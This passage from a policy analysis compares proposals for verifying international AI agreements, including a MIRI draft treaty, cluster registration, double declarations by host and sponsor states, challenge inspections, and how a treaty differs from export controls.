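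*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It treats accounting for all use of known data centers and showing that nobody has hidden ones as separate tasks. Alder's cluster could fall under either, depending on whether state B has declared the building. The paper's six layers of verification include devices on or near the chips, which show what a cluster is doing but not necessarily for whom. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence are better suited to identifying a sponsor. Intelligence may also be feasible without the other state's cooperation, so it is the natural choice for investigating a state that has not joined the agreement.

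Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing verification hardware in data centers and building a data center, checked by all sides, where they can analyze sensitive information privately. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The hardware would have to go into Birch's building in state B, so state B would have to agree even if the rule was aimed at state A.

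*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Alder's remote commands would pass through it, though data that engineers carried in by hand might not. The paper does not cover undeclared compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a treaty body, modeled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons, with authority to inspect in all the states that sign. The body would have no authority to inspect in a host state that has not signed.

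### The draft treaty from MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Each party would register every cluster within its jurisdiction that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. It would complete the first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A single server with eight B200s exceeds the threshold, and the US limit on unlicensed rental is 47 times higher.

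The register would list each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections, but not its owner or users. The draft doesn't define "jurisdiction", but an appendix tells each country to find the clusters within its borders, so state B would presumably register Alder's.

Another article requires each party to report training runs above 10^22 operations before they start, including those by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Since Alder is in state A, A would apparently have to report the run, while B registers the chips. The draft comes close to requiring a double declaration, although it doesn't require the verifier to match the two reports. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16,000 B200s would pass the reporting threshold in 13 minutes and the draft's absolute training limit of 10^24 operations in 22 hours. State A would therefore have to report almost any training on the cluster,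 but not the running of finished models.

The draft also covers a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state must prevent the part of the activity it is responsible for. But that passage concerns banned research and does not require anyone to declare the cluster.

The draft handles chip movements much faster than the Additional Protocol does. Parties give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and the treaty's technical body has to approve it. For international transfers, the sending and receiving states both coordinate with that body on routing and receipt. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent monitored chips inside member states, although Scher and colleagues note that parties could ban this too.

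An international AI agreement might make foreign hosting more common. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues also mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if a party withdrew from the agreement.

### Two declarations for one cluster

In a full double declaration, state B would report every customer that uses more than an agreed amount of compute at a site. State A would report every foreign cluster where its government or companies use more than that amount. Both reports would identify the provider, the site, the chips and the dates.

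The threshold could start at the US rule's limit of about 758 H100s, since BIS already expects data centers to look for Chinese customers of that size. If Chinese firms rented all of the 1.03 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate in blocks just above this limit, the verifier would have about 1,360 pairs of entries to compare, which a small staff could do.

The form would have to ask for the customer's ultimate parent company. Otherwise, Norway would report that Nscale's customer was Spring, a company in Singapore, while China would report ByteDance. The verifier would then see two unmatched reports for the same cluster.

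| State B reports | State A reports | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 chips for Alder | 16,000 chips at Birch | Makes an occasional spot check |
| 16,000 chips for Alder | Nothing | Asks A why the cluster is missing |
| Nothing | 16,000 chips at Birch | Asks B why the cluster is missing |
| 16,000 chips for a reseller | 12,000 chips at Birch | Asks B who uses the other 4,000 |
| Nothing, or 16,000 chips for Birch's own use | Nothing | Has no mismatch to ask about |

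Most mismatches would have innocent explanations, so the verifier should first ask the state to explain. MIRI's draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the treaty's council can order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the state must grant access within 24 hours.

The system gives each government a reason to report honestly, because neither can be sure what the other will say. A host that depends on imported chips would risk losing its supply if it left a customer out of its report and that customer's own government declared the deal. This works only while the two governments' interests differ.

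If state B is outside the agreement, nobody files the host's report. State A still has to declare what Alder uses there, and exporting states can report the chips they have sent. In a similar case under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party with a facility in a non-member state must take all necessary measures to get inspectors in, and if it fails, it has to show that it tried. An AI agreement could be stricter and forbid companies in member states from using large clusters that inspectors can't visit.

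The agreement could also attach conditions to the chips themselves. An older set of IAEA rules is meant to keep assistance that passes through the agency from serving military purposes (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Safeguards of this type still cover particular facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT either, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Neither approach would cover smuggled chips or those made by a state outside the agreement.

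A complicit host is harder to deal with. States A and B could agree to report nothing, or B could report the cluster as Birch's own. Either way, their declarations would match. If B left out the chips altogether, exporters' records would still show that they had arrived. But if B declared the chips and lied only about the customer, every chip would be where B said it was. To detect the lie, the verifier would need Birch's records, an informant or equipment that shows what the cluster is doing. The draft's protection for whistleblowers would help, because it covers contractors and suppliers and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation.

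The double declaration helps least when the sponsor never signs a contract. For example, Alder could lend money to Cedar, Birch could train a model as its own project, and an employee could carry the model to state A. State B would then truthfully report that Birch used its own cluster, and state A might report nothing because its government didn't know about the arrangement. The agreement could require Birch to report anyone who had financed most of the cluster or received a copy of the model, but Birch might lie. A limit on the training runs allowed on any cluster would still work, and would be harder to evade than a rule that depends on knowing the sponsor, because inspectors could stop an oversized run without knowing who would get the model.

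### How a treaty differs from export controls

Export controls are one government's rules for its own technology, and the US rules exempt American buyers from some licences. A treaty would bind all parties, including the United States, which would have to report large clusters that American developers rent in Norway or the Gulf. As a host, the United States would also have to report Chinese companies that use chips on its territory, a case the November rule does not appear to cover. International inspectors could visit Oracle's cluster in Johor.

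A state that has joined a treaty has also accepted inspections in principle, whereas BIS officers depend on the host government's cooperation for each visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

Powerful states often keep ways to avoid inspection under international agreements. The NPT requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention formally applies equally to all its members, but the US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

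MIRI's draft has a similar weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of a cluster it was sponsoring abroad. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both powers all the information its technical body collects, so a veto would at least look suspicious.

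A drawback of this sharing is that the United States and China would each learn the location and size of all the other's registered clusters. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, but other parties might see these exceptions as unfair or as a way to hide a project.

The export-control evidence also comes from an easier setting, because most of the known sponsors had little reason to hide. Under a treaty, the sponsor's own government would fill in one of the declarations, and that government might be running the secret project. It could tell banks, registrars and cloud companies to keep quiet, which Alibaba or ByteDance could not do in Malaysia.

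Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty. It would still give the United States and China something that export controls cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if inspectors could check how buyers used exported chips, the United States could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and its companies could sell more chips. China might regain access to those chips, and the United States would get inspectors inside Chinese data centers.
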